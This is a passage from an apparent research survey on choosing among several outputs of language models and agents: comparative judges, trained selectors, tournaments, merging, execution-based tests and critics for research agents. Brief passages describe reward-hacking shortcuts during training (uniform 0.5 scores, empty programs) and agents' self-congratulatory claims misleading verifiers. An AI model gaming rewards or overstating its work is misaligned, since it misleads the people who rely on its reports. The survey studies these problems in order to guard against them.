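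Toshniwal and colleagues tested GenSelect on 256 problems from two American mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each problem and also judged them, both for separate scoring and for GenSelect.

| How the answer was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single solution | 60.0% |
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 66.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| QwQ-32B judging each solution separately | 69.1% |
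| GenSelect, one run | 72.1% |
| GenSelect, vote over eight runs | 73.4% |
| Perfect selector | 85.2% |

Judging solutions separately recovers 36% of the possible gain over a single solution, one run of GenSelect recovers 48%, and eight runs recover 53%. The reward model did worse than a vote, which Toshniwal and colleagues attribute to its training on a different kind of solution. The fairest comparison is between the two uses of QwQ-32B, since the judge is the same. One run of GenSelect leads by only three points, or about eight problems out of 256, but it also needed just five comparisons per problem, while the separate judge had to read 64 solutions one by one.

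The five comparisons are four groups of 16 and a final between the four winners. A knockout in pairs would need 63 comparisons in six rounds. Toshniwal and colleagues tried several group sizes on the same 64 solutions:

| Solutions read together | Comparisons | Rounds | One run | Vote over eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 6 | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 21 | 3 | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 72.3% | 73.4% |
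| 16 | 5 | 2 | 72.1% | 73.4% |

Group size made almost no difference to accuracy, so the gain over separate judging seems to come from comparing solutions at all, not from seeing many at once. Larger groups are still worth using because they need fewer calls.

It is a little surprising that the pairwise knockout held up so well. If only one of 64 solutions is correct, it has to win six times in a row, and a judge that prefers the correct solution 90% of the time, independently in each round, would select it only 53% of the time. But most problems have several correct solutions, so losing one early does little harm.

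Selection can also beat the simplest alternative, which is to spend the same computation on more samples and take a vote. With QwQ-32B, voting over 32 solutions solved 68.0% of the problems, while generating 16 solutions and running GenSelect 16 times solved 71.9%. For the stronger model DeepSeek-R1-0528, the figures were 84.4% and 87.1%. At a quarter of that budget, however, voting was marginally better for DeepSeek (82.8% against 82.4%).

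### Training a small model to choose

QwQ-32B could choose among several outputs without special training, but much smaller models could not. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, for this task.

The researchers took 37,000 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved less than half the time and had it write solutions, which an automatic checker marked right or wrong. They grouped these solutions into sets of 2 to 16. Each set had at least one correct solution, but no more than half were correct, so choosing at random would succeed at most half the time. In training, the selector read a set, reasoned about it and chose one solution, earning a reward if that solution was correct. The researchers trained a second selector in the same way on programming problems,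 using unit tests to mark the programs.

The table shows how well the two selectors chose among eight candidates, first from the small model itself and then from a stronger one with 8 billion parameters. The AIME and HMMT rows use the selector trained on mathematics, and the LiveCodeBench rows use the one trained on code.

| Generator and test | One sample | Majority vote | Trained selector | Perfect selector | Recovery |
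|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, AIME 2024 | 45.42% | 63.33% | 65.00% | 70.00% | 80% |
| 1.7B, HMMT 2025 | 25.00% | 25.00% | 36.25% | 53.33% | 40% |
| 1.7B, LiveCodeBench | 33.45% | – | 36.84% | 45.59% | 28% |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 76.25% | 83.81% | 85.83% | 90.00% | 70% |
| 8B, HMMT 2025 | 40.42% | 50.00% | 56.25% | 56.67% | 97% |
| 8B, LiveCodeBench | 55.78% | – | 56.51% | 66.96% | 7% |

The 80% recovery in the first row is (65.00 − 45.42)/(70.00 − 45.42), and the 28% for code is (36.84 − 33.45)/(45.59 − 33.45). A majority vote achieves most of the gain in the first row, since it scored 63.33% on AIME 2024. The selector added 1.67 points to that, which is half a problem on a 30-problem exam. HMMT 2025 is better evidence that the selector does something a vote can't, because voting on the small model's answers was no better there than taking one sample, while the selector gained 11 points.

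Toshniwal and colleagues give two reasons for the weaker results on code. First, unit tests are less reliable than the checker for mathematics. A buggy program can pass a limited set of tests, and a correct one can fail because of its formatting or running time, so some of the rewards in training were wrong. Second, judging a program takes more kinds of knowledge, including the algorithm, its speed and how it handles unusual inputs.

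An 8B model that was prompted to select but not trained to scored 41.24% on the small model's programs, a recovery of 64%. So a model can tell many of the right programs from the wrong ones by reading them, but the 1.7B selector didn't learn to. The selector trained on mathematics did nearly as well on code (36.45%) as the one trained on code, while the code selector was no help on HMMT. That fits the first explanation, since cleaner rewards seem to have taught a more general skill.

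The selectors were trained only on solutions from the 1.7B model, so the lower half of the table shows whether their skill carries over to a stronger generator. It did in mathematics, where the small selector recovered nearly everything that could be recovered on HMMT 2025 from a model almost five times its size. There is little sign of transfer in code, because the small selector's gain of 0.73 points was about as large as the variation between runs.

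### Finer scores and fewer comparisons

LLM-as-a-Verifier, the weighted-score method of Kwok and colleagues, involves no training. To score each of two trajectories, it also averages over several criteria and repeated judgements:

R = average, over criteria and repetitions, of Σ p(v) · v

Here v runs over the 20 possible scores and p(v) is the probability the judge assigns to each. In the usual setting, the judge repeats its judgement eight times for each of three criteria. For coding agents, the criteria are whether the attempt met all the requirements, whether the final output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. The judge gave the successful attempt the higher score in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs with any one criterion, and in 78.3% with all three.

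The method rescales R to lie between 0 and 1, and turns the two scores into a probability that the first trajectory is better:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_i − R_j))

If one attempt scores 0.9 and the other 0.6, P is 0.57, so the first attempt gets 0.57 of a win and the second gets 0.43. Even scores of 1 and 0 give a P of only 0.73. A narrow preference therefore counts for less than a clear one, and no single comparison can decide the outcome.

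To compare every pair among 20 candidates would take 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues' "pivot tournament" reduces this in two stages. It first arranges the N candidates in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbors, which takes N comparisons. The k candidates with the best results become pivots. Every other candidate then meets each pivot, and the pivots meet one another. The candidate with the highest average result wins. The total is

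N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

For N = 20 and k = 3, that is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, or slightly fewer because the second stage skips pairs that have already been compared in the ring. Most of the comparisons therefore involve candidates with a real chance of being right.

On Terminal-Bench, with 20 attempts per task, a single attempt succeeded 52.64% of the time. Choosing with three pivots raised this to 66.17%, nine pivots gave 67.13%, and comparing every pair gave 67.42%. Singh and colleagues' scheme, which repeatedly matches candidates with similar results, as in a Swiss chess tournament, reached 65.62% with slightly fewer comparisons than the three-pivot version. These schemes all scored within two points of one another, so which tournament is used seems to matter much less than whether one is used at all.

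LLM-as-a-Verifier's gains on other benchmarks are smaller than the jump from 52.64%. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues took one attempt from each of three models, with an average success rate of 76.1%. The judge's choices raised this to 78.2%. A perfect selector would have reached 84.4%, so the judge achieved 25% of the possible gain. Always choosing the attempt by Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models, would have given 76.8%. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in simulated medical records, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised its success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

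The judge on SWE-bench Verified was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older and weaker than some of the models it judged. One reason for the choice is that the method needs the probabilities behind each score, which the providers of many leading models don't release. To get around this, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of each pair of trajectories and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the scores. This picked the better trajectory in 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% when GPT-5.5 gave the scores itself.

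### What training adds, and whether a generator can choose for itself

Training makes a large difference for small models. When Toshniwal and colleagues only prompted the 1.7B model to select among its own AIME 2024 solutions, it scored 48.75%, a recovery of 14%, compared with a recovery of 80% after training. They suspect that a model this small is too specialised in solving problems to properly follow an instruction to choose. But prompting alone got an 8B model to 65.83%, slightly better than the trained small one. So training is partly a way of getting a larger model's judgement from a model that takes less compute to run.

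For larger models the evidence is mixed. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested a prompted judge that chose among eight solutions by comparing them in pairs, in a knockout. The judge averaged 67.6% over seven benchmarks, the same as a process reward model with 7 billion parameters and less than the 69.3% of one with 72 billion. This is evidence against the claim that comparing always beats scoring. The judge was ahead of both reward models on MATH and on olympiad problems, but well behind on science and engineering questions (70.5%, against 74.5% and 81.1%).

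*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also ran a knockout among eight solutions on MATH, but used judges trained to reason about pairs. These judges beat the same two reward models, and their accuracy rose with each round. Because the prompted judge had also beaten those models on MATH, these two results don't show how much of the advantage came from training and how much from comparing solutions.

In these methods, the same model can generate the solutions and select among them. In the tests on 256 competition problems, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-0528 both chose among their own solutions. DeepSeek scored 84.0% with a vote and 87.1% with 32 runs of GenSelect per problem. QwQ's score rose from 68.4% to 73.0%, although GenSelect did worse than the vote on one of the five exams in the set.

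Moshkov and colleagues tested whether a stronger model would choose better among a model's solutions than the model itself. They had trained models of several sizes both to solve problems and to choose among solutions, using 565,000 examples in which QwQ-32B had made a correct choice. On HMMT problems, their 14B model scored 72.4% when choosing among its own solutions and 71.9% when their 32B model chose for it. Even for the 1.5B model, the larger selector was better by only 0.6 points. A model's blind spots apparently matter less when it compares its own attempts than the record of self-critique suggests, probably because a model that makes a mistake in one attempt often avoids it in another.

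Singh and colleagues went further and trained one model to write programs and to judge pairs of them at the same time. At each step the model wrote several programs for a problem, tests marked them, and the model then read them in pairs and scored each between 0 and 1. Two shortcuts threatened to spoil the training:

- The model could give every program 0.5, which is never far wrong and says nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore paid a reward only for scores within 0.2 of the truth, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one.
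- The model could write empty programs, which are easy to mark as wrong. They therefore trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

The resulting model solved 53.9% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench when it chose among 16 of its own programs. A model trained the same way, but to score programs one at a time, solved 47.4%. Learning to judge programs also seems to have made the model better at writing them. On CodeContests, its single attempts succeeded 8.7 points more often than those of a model trained only to write programs, though the advantage was under three points on the two versions of LiveCodeBench.

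### Long prompts, order and large pools

Reading candidates together is hardest when they are long. Sixteen summaries of mathematical solutions fit in one prompt, but the trajectories of agents that search the web can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens each. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) keep the trajectories out of the prompt and give the judge, AggAgent, tools to search and read them. AggAgent starts with the final answers, notes where they disagree, searches the trajectories for keywords and reads selected passages in full. With eight attempts per question, this added 5.7% to the cost of producing the attempts. Summarizing every trajectory beforehand added 41% and gave worse results on average.

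The order of the candidates can also affect the choice, because a language model may be biased toward whatever comes first or last. The ring in LLM-as-a-Verifier puts every candidate once in the first position and once in the second, so a bias toward either position cancels out on average. A single run of GenSelect has no such guarantee. In their final tests, Toshniwal and colleagues shuffled the solutions for each of 32 runs and took a vote, which reduces the bias but multiplies the compute required.

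Moshkov and colleagues found that most of GenSelect's improvement came from choosing among a small number of solutions. It became unstable with more than 32 solutions, because they no longer fit in one prompt and the result depended on which subset was included. For larger pools, Moshkov and colleagues suggest drawing 16 solutions at random several times and taking a vote over the winners.

Comparison also takes time. A system can score each candidate as soon as it is finished, but it can't compare all of them until the slowest one is done. In a knockout, each round also has to wait for the previous one. GenSelect's reasoning can be as long as the solutions it compares. Moshkov and colleagues shortened it by training their models to write only a brief summary of the comparison, which lowered accuracy by 1 to 2%.

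### Choosing one answer or merging several

A model that has read all the candidates could combine their best parts into a new answer instead of picking one. In the median example, it could take the sorting from candidate A and the averaging from candidate C and write a correct program even without B. A selector given only A and C would fail, since both are wrong. Merging can therefore exceed the limit that coverage sets on selection.

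Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained AggLM to do this. They started from the same Qwen3-1.7B as the small selector above and used the same kind of reward. AggLM reads eight solutions, with a warning that any, all or none may be correct, and writes its own solution. On AIME 2024 it scored 70.69%, compared with 67.92% for a majority vote and 63.57% for the same model without this training.

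The choice of training problems mattered a lot. Training only on hard sets, where the majority was wrong, gave 64.22% on AIME 2024, hardly better than no training. Adding every easy set gave 66.20%. Training on all the hard sets and a smaller number of easy ones worked best.

The two small models allow a rough comparison between merging solutions and choosing one, since both worked on eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B. The sampling differed, as did the problems used for training, so only a large difference in results would be meaningful.

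| Test | Recovery by merging (AggLM) | Recovery by choosing (1.7B selector) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77% | 80% |
| AIME 2025 | 56% | 74% |
| HMMT 2025 | 43% | 40% |

Merging has no clear advantage here, although in principle it could have exceeded 100%. One explanation is that models asked to merge often copy one of the inputs, a finding from earlier research that Toshniwal and colleagues give as a reason for training a selector instead. Merging rarely produces something new and correct on problems with a single right answer. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), it gave a correct answer on about 1% of questions where every candidate was wrong. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which uses abstract visual puzzles, judging the candidates together solved seven more puzzles than a majority vote, and in all seven the right answer was in the minority.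 Letting the judges also write merged solutions solved one more.

Merging can also lose correct answers. Singh and colleagues studied a method that repeatedly merges small groups of solutions. With each round, the share of problems with at least one correct solution left in the pool fell, so the method was discarding or spoiling correct minority solutions. Selection can reduce this loss. When they used pairwise judging after every two rounds to keep the better half of the pool, the method reached 93.3% on AIME 2025, and merging alone took longer to reach a similar score.

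Another approach is to train the generator with merging in mind. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains one model to generate candidate answers and to merge them, with a different reward for each job. The generation reward goes to the whole set of candidates if any of them is right, which encourages variety, and the merging reward goes to the merged answer if it is right.

The case for merging is much stronger when the output is a long report. Lee and colleagues compared AggAgent, which writes a new answer, with a version that had to adopt one of the eight existing ones. The two were fairly close on questions with short factual answers, but merging did much better on research reports and detailed medical answers. A short answer is usually either right or wrong, but one report may have the best evidence on one point and another report on the next. A selector has to take a report's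 weak parts along with its strong ones.

But merging makes the result harder to check. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that a system can test every candidate in advance, so the one a selector chooses needs no further testing. A merged answer is new, so someone has to test it from scratch. A reviewer can also consult the trajectory that produced a selected program, including any tests the agent ran, but a merged program has no such record.

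## What execution results and metadata add

GenSelect and most reward models judge candidates by reading them. Some researchers would focus less on improving the judge and more on giving it better evidence. They think a modest model that is given a program's execution results will often choose better than a strong one that has to predict them.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) found support for this view in *CodePRM*, where they trained a process reward model to score the steps of a generator's plan for a program. The scores decided which of several programs to keep. When trained with the method that works in mathematics, the model chose no better than random. A step in a mathematical solution often contains a partial result that a judge can check, while a step in a plan for a program may be something like "sort the events by time", which looks fine whether or not the code works. The model chose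 much better once it could also read the finished program and the error messages from its public tests. But the researchers also changed the training labels from right or wrong to the share of hidden tests passed, so the extra evidence may not explain the whole improvement.

Each kind of evidence has its own blind spots:

| Evidence | What a critic can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
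| Test log | Whether the program gave the expected results on the inputs someone chose | How it behaves on other inputs, and whether the expected results were right |
| Error trace | Where the program crashed | Mistakes that produce a wrong result without a crash |
| Runtime | Whether the program was fast enough on the data used | Whether its output is correct, and how it copes with larger inputs |
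| Validation score | How well a solution did on data held back for checking | How it will do on the final test |
| Diff (the changed lines) | What a patch touches, and whether that fits the reported problem | Effects on code outside the diff |
| Repository files | Which other functions depend on the changed code | Whether the patched program runs |
| Trajectory | What the agent tried, checked and saw | Anything the agent never looked at |

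Running code also has practical drawbacks. Each task may need its own environment, and many candidates may pass exactly the same tests (*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, 2026). Judges that read code without running it need fewer resources, but they can respond to style instead of correctness.

Even a score from real runs can be a poor guide when the candidates are close. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives agents a development score as they work and grades them on hidden cases. Across the versions that an agent saved during a run, the two scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.63. Picking the version with the best development score instead of the last one barely changed the hidden score (−0.0008), though even a perfect choice would have gained only 0.028.

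### An input on which two programs differ

Suppose a bug report complains that a function called `unique` returns duplicates. According to the report, it should return each value once, in the order in which the values first appear. Two visible tests check that [1, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2] and that [3, 3, 3] becomes [3]. An agent has written two patches:

- Patch A removes the duplicates and sorts what is left.
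- Patch B goes through the list and keeps each value it has not seen before.

Both patches pass both tests, because the values in the tests happen to be in ascending order already. A critic that can run code could choose between them in three steps:

1. It notices that only A sorts, so it writes an input on which sorting matters, [3, 1, 3].
2. It runs both patches. A returns [1, 3] and B returns [3, 1].
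3. It checks the results against the bug report. The value 3 appears first, so B is right.

The critic could see what both programs actually produced, so it didn't have to predict their outputs or work out the right answer in advance, as someone writing a test must. Working out the answer would have been easy here, but for a program that plans delivery routes it could be as hard as the original task, and judging between two actual outputs is often easier.

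The method fails if both patches sort, because then no input will separate them. It also can't settle questions that the bug report leaves open, such as whether 1 and 1.0 count as duplicates. Given [1, 1.0], one patch might keep both values and another only the first.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) built S*, a system that chooses among candidate programs by running them. A model first writes inputs, and S* runs all the candidates on them and groups those with matching outputs. For each pair of groups, the model then writes inputs meant to make a program from one group and a program from the other give different outputs, looks at the real outputs and picks a winner. S* returns a program from the group with the most wins. The model that picks the winners is GPT-4o mini, which was prompted but not trained for the job.

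One study compared ways of choosing among eight programs from each of four generators on LiveCodeBench. In every case, the public tests had already filtered the programs.

| How the system chose after the public tests | Average success |
|---|---|
| At random among the programs that passed | 53.8% |
| Most self-written tests passed | 55.3% |
| A model comparing programs by reading them | 55.7% |
| Distinguishing inputs, then a model's judgement | 57.5% |

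The paper gives 53.1% for self-written tests and concludes that they did not help, but its results for the four generators average 55.3%. Self-written tests therefore helped a little, about as much as reading, and distinguishing inputs helped more than either. The advantage of distinguishing inputs over reading was under two points, and the researchers ran the experiments only once, but it appeared with all four generators.

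The method uses inputs that distinguish the programs and a model that judges the resulting outputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a variant that goes back to voting instead of using a model as the judge. Two programs each gain a point whenever their outputs match, and the program with the most points wins.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Coding agents usually write tests while they work, and a selector can reuse those tests. According to *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), such tests must be sound, meaning that correct programs pass them, and discriminative, meaning that some wrong programs fail them.

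An agent's tests are least useful for judging its own patch, because a misunderstanding of the task will affect both. In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A single run solved about 339 tasks on average. Choosing among the eight patches by testing each one only with its own run's tests solved 346 tasks, while testing every patch with the tests from all eight runs solved 376. At least one of the eight patches was correct on 408 tasks, which is the most that any selection method could have solved. No model took part in the selection.

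The tests account for only part of this result. A baseline that took the first patch in an order based on size solved 362 tasks, only 14 fewer than the system that used the tests. On 304 of the 495 tasks with usable patches, at least two patches tied for the best test score, and the system took the shortest of those.

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) used a model to choose among such close candidates. Each of ten runs produced a patch and a test script. The system ran every script on every patch and kept the three patches that passed the most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted but not trained to select, then wrote new tests to tell the three apart. After seeing the results, it either wrote another test or chose a patch. Having the model read all ten patches and choose one worked worse than counting passed tests. Having it read only the top three worked better than counting, and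 having it write new tests for them worked best. Selection accounted for $132 of the system's total cost of $2,292, so the extra evidence cost little compared with the patches.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained both parts of their selector. One model looks through the repository and writes tests. A second, the verifier, reads a trajectory and estimates the chance that the patch is correct. The combined selector keeps the patches that the verifier scores highest, drops those that break existing features, and picks the one that passes the most new tests, using the verifier's score to break ties. With 26 attempts per task, choosing by tests alone solved 43.7% of tasks, choosing by the verifier alone solved 42.8%, and combining them solved 51.0%.

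The combination works because the two methods have different weaknesses. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the leading correct patches from the leading wrong ones. Many tests failed to reproduce the bug, and many others rejected even the official solution because they had bugs of their own. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. The damage was probably smaller because the tests were limited to patches that the verifier already rated highly. Without that limit, the combined score was 49.8%.

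Generating more tests also helped more than generating more patches. With 16 attempts per task, the success rate was 47.6%. Five more attempts raised it to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test writer raised it to 49.3%.

| System | Selector | Attempts | One attempt | Selected | Coverage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMonkeys | Test votes, then a prompted model that writes new tests | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
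| R2E-Gym | Trained test writer and trained verifier | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| Kozuchi Agent | Tests from all runs, no model | 8 | 67.7% | 74.8% | 81.6% | 51% |

All three systems recover about half of the possible gain on SWE-bench Verified. Their generators differ too much to tell which selector is best, but a selector clearly doesn't need training to recover that much.

Training a critic seems to help most when there are few tests. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) compares ways to choose among programs that had passed two visible tests. On 45 of 200 tasks, both correct and incorrect programs had passed. A naive choice was right on 24 of these tasks, and a trained critic was right on 42.

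### Why more samples don't identify the right one

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that no number of samples can replace this kind of evidence. The proof uses their counterexample, in which one bad action is hidden among many equally common ones. Suppose a comparator, a critic that chooses between two candidates, is given actions 1 and 2. To be useful, it must choose 2 more than half of the time if 1 is the bad action, and 1 more than half of the time if 2 is. But the samples look the same in both cases, however many there are, so the comparator must behave the same way in both, and it can't favor both actions.

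A test breaks the deadlock. Suppose it always passes correct candidates and fails wrong ones with probability p. A simple comparator can run the test on both candidates, choose the one that passes if the other fails, and otherwise toss a coin. It will choose the correct candidate with probability

p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2

A sound test never rejects a correct candidate. Suppose it rejects a wrong one with probability p. A comparator that is given one correct and one wrong candidate, follows the test, and guesses at random when both pass will pick the correct one with probability 1/2 + p/2. Its comparator edge, the amount by which this probability exceeds one half, is p/2. A sound test that catches 60% of wrong candidates therefore gives an edge of 0.3 without any judgement by the comparator.

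A critic is unnecessary when a test can catch every error. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, a simple program can check whether a plan works. Choosing among five plans per puzzle with either this checker or a full committee of critics and comparators solved 99.0% of puzzles, compared with 59.5% for the first plan alone. The run with the checker used 18 million tokens, all for writing the plans, while the run with the committee used 114 million.

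### Critics and comparators on SWE-bench Verified

Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each software task, where the selector had no perfect checker. The same model, prompted but not trained for selection, then judged the patches in two stages.

In the critic stage, the model reads the bug report and one patch, and answers whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything. It does this five times per patch, and the system drops any patch that never gets a yes. In the comparator stage, the model reads two of the remaining patches. Before choosing A, B or a tie, it must state a suspected cause of the bug, list what each patch changes, and check for side effects. It is instructed not to prefer a patch for being longer or more ambitious. The model compares each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if it is chosen both times. The system selects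 the patch with the most wins.

This selector raised the success rate from 67.0% to 76.4%, with coverage at 79.0%. It therefore recovered 78% of the gap between the baseline and coverage, or 75% if the baseline is the average of the eight patches (68.4%) instead of a separate single run.

That result counts against the view that evidence matters most, because neither stage ran code or used test logs. The success only partly carried over to other generators. With patches from three other models, a comparator without the critic stage recovered 58%, 46% and 27% of the possible gain. It did worst on patches by Gemma-4-31B, where its choices solved 61.0% of the tasks, while always taking the shortest patch would have solved 62.8%.

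A more direct test of the value of evidence kept the patches fixed and changed only whether the comparator could also read the repository. The patches came from Qwen3.6-27B and had a coverage of 79.2%. Access to the repository raised the comparator's edge from 0.04 to 0.09, its success rate from 67.0% to 69.6%, and its recovery from 24% to 40%.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The recovery figures imply a baseline of about 63%, but elsewhere the paper gives 66.4% as the average for this generator's patches and reports a 72.3% success rate from another comparator run on them. Access to the repository also made each judgement much slower.

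Recovery was higher on tasks where the comparator had a larger edge. The edge in the table counts a tie as half right, so it equals the share of untied pairs multiplied by how far the comparator's accuracy on those pairs exceeds one half.

| Task | Ties | Accuracy when it chose | Edge | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, harder problems | 15% | 98% | 0.40 | 85% |
| GSM-Plus, school mathematics | 18% | 97% | 0.38 | 77% |
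| LiveCodeBench | 35% | 78% | 0.18 | 46% |
| SWE-bench, with the repository | 33% | 63% | 0.09 | 40% |
| SWE-bench, patches only | 32% | 56% | 0.04 | 24% |

The tasks also use different generators and judges, so the pattern is only suggestive. A comparator can make results worse if its preferences don't match the goal. On CommonGen, which scores a text by whether it includes every required concept, adding comparators lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%.

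### How far repeated votes can help

If a comparator is right slightly more often than not, many votes should be more reliable than one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues turn this into a bound. When at least one candidate is correct, the chance of choosing a wrong one is at most

k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²)

- k is the number of candidates.
- β is the chance that a single critic reading rejects a wrong candidate.
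- m is the number of critic readings per candidate.
- σ is the comparator edge.
- r is the number of comparator votes per pair, which must be odd.
- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

A wrong candidate survives m independent critic readings with probability at most (1 − β)^m. If it survives, the majority of r independent votes fails to prefer a given correct candidate with probability at most e^(−2rσ²), by Hoeffding's inequality. There are fewer than k² pairs of a correct and a wrong candidate, so the formula multiplies by k² to cover them all. If every remaining correct candidate beats every remaining wrong one, the candidate with the most wins must be correct.

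For eight candidates and no critic stage, the bound is 64e^(−2rσ²). It falls to 5% when r = ln(1,280)/(2σ²), or about 3.58/σ². That takes about 440 votes per pair with an edge of 0.09 and about 40 with an edge of 0.3. Because the edge is squared, doubling it cuts the number of votes needed to a quarter. In this model, the repository access that raised the edge from 0.04 to 0.09 would cut the number by about four-fifths.

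The critic stage can reduce these numbers only if the critic can recognize wrong candidates. On SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-27B as a critic accepted 94% of correct patches but rejected only 4% of wrong ones. Five such readings would multiply the bound by 0.96^5, or 0.82, which is a small reduction. The bound also assumes that critics never reject a correct candidate. If each reading rejects one with probability γ, m readings add mγ to the bound, which is 0.3 for this critic (γ = 0.06, m = 5).

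In practice, nearly all of the benefit came from the first vote. On the patches by GPT-5.4 nano, using comparators alone:

| Votes per pair | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 68.40% | $0.90 |
| 1 | 75.48% | $0.97 |
| 3 | 76.16% | $1.10 |
| 5 | 76.19% | $1.24 |
| 15 | 75.89% | $1.85 |

One vote can do so well because the bound describes a worst case. It requires every correct candidate to beat every wrong one, but a real tournament can still pick a correct candidate after several mistakes. If six of eight patches are correct, one of them will probably win even with an unreliable comparator. The factor k² also counts 64 pairs, although eight candidates can form at most 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong patch. Using 16 reduces the 440 votes to about 360.

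The lack of improvement after three votes has a different cause. The bound assumes that the comparator has the same minimum edge on every pair and that its votes are independent, but repeated votes come from the same model reading the same text. A comparator that is right 59% of the time on average might have a 59% chance of being right on each pair. With independent votes, a majority of three would then be right 63% of the time, and a majority of hundreds would almost always be right. But the comparator might instead be always right on 59% of pairs and always wrong on the other 41%. Its average edge would still be 0.09, but more votes would not make it more accurate. Real comparators are somewhere in between. Correcting a mistake that every vote shares takes new information, such as a test result or the code of a function that the patch calls.

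### When running every candidate costs too much

Running eight small programs takes seconds, but training eight machine-learning models can take days. AI research agents can therefore propose many more experiments than they have time to run, and a critic can help choose which ones to try.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested this on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU for each. At every step, the agent proposed 15 programs. The selector was given earlier solutions and their validation scores and compared the programs in a pairwise knockout. Only the winner ran. Qwen3.6-27B proposed the programs and, without extra training, also chose among them. Foster and colleagues had found language models unreliable at predicting an experiment's actual score, so they asked the selector only which program looked more promising.

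A second version of the selector could run pilot experiments, such as a short training run, using Python and command-line tools in a copy of the agent's environment. It wrote up its findings before the final comparison.

| How the agent chose its next experiment | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading the proposals | 0.711 |
| By reading them together with pilot results | 0.729 |
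| By running all 15 and taking the best validation score | 0.748 |

A score of 1 matches the best published result, and 0 is the worst result any agent obtained. Choosing by reading the proposals achieved 42% of the gain from running everything, and pilots raised this to 70%. The last row is a ceiling that no real agent could reach, because only the chosen program's running time counted toward the 24 hours. Time spent on pilots also counted for the agent that used them, so it started more slowly and overtook the others later. Both selectors reached the random agent's final score after about 15 hours.

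Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to make such predictions without pilots. Each critic reads a description of the current solution and a proposed change, and predicts whether the change will improve the result, leave it the same or make it worse. The critics were trained on data from about 26,500 changes that agents had made and tested. The critic with 9 billion parameters was right 60.7% of the time, and the one with 35 billion was right 63.3% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was only prompted, was right 46.6% of the time.

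The effect on finished solutions was smaller. For each experiment, Gemini proposed 16 ideas and the critic chose one to test. Across 11 areas of machine learning, the average score was 38.8 without a critic, 39.9 with Gemini as the critic and 41.5 with the trained 9B critic. The largest improvement, from 18.0 to 32.6 on language-model tasks, can't be due to the training, because the same 9B model reached 32.5 without that training. Excluding that area, the averages were 40.8 with no critic, 41.9 with Gemini and 42.4 with the trained critic. Using a critic therefore improved the average score, but the trained critic did only slightly better than a strong prompted model.

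*MLE-World* (2026) chose among four candidate programs by predicting which would run properly. This raised the share of chosen programs that produced a valid submission from 26.1% to 41.9%. Predicting which of the working programs would score best was harder. Running all four and ranking them by validation score gave a result 2.65 points better than ranking them by predicted score.

*From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026) proposes a critic to decide whether a new database design is worth a lengthy benchmark, but leaves open how much evidence the critic needs. Source code might be enough, or the critic might also need performance data from earlier designs or a few quick measurements of the new one.

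### Metadata that invites shortcuts

More metadata can also make a critic worse if it learns to rely on something that usually accompanies success but doesn't cause it. In an agent's trajectory, the obvious example is the agent's own opinion of its work. Jain and colleagues examined which passages their verifier weighted most when it approved a wrong patch. The two that stood out were both the agent's own claims. One was a list of achievements, including reproducing the issue and handling edge cases, and the other began with a statement that the fix worked.

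A verifier given the full trajectory and the final patch solved 42.8% of the tasks, compared with 37.6% for one given only the patch. Removing just the agent's thoughts, while keeping its actions and their results, gave 41.4%. Most of the trajectory's value therefore seems to come from the actions and results, although the thoughts helped slightly on average.

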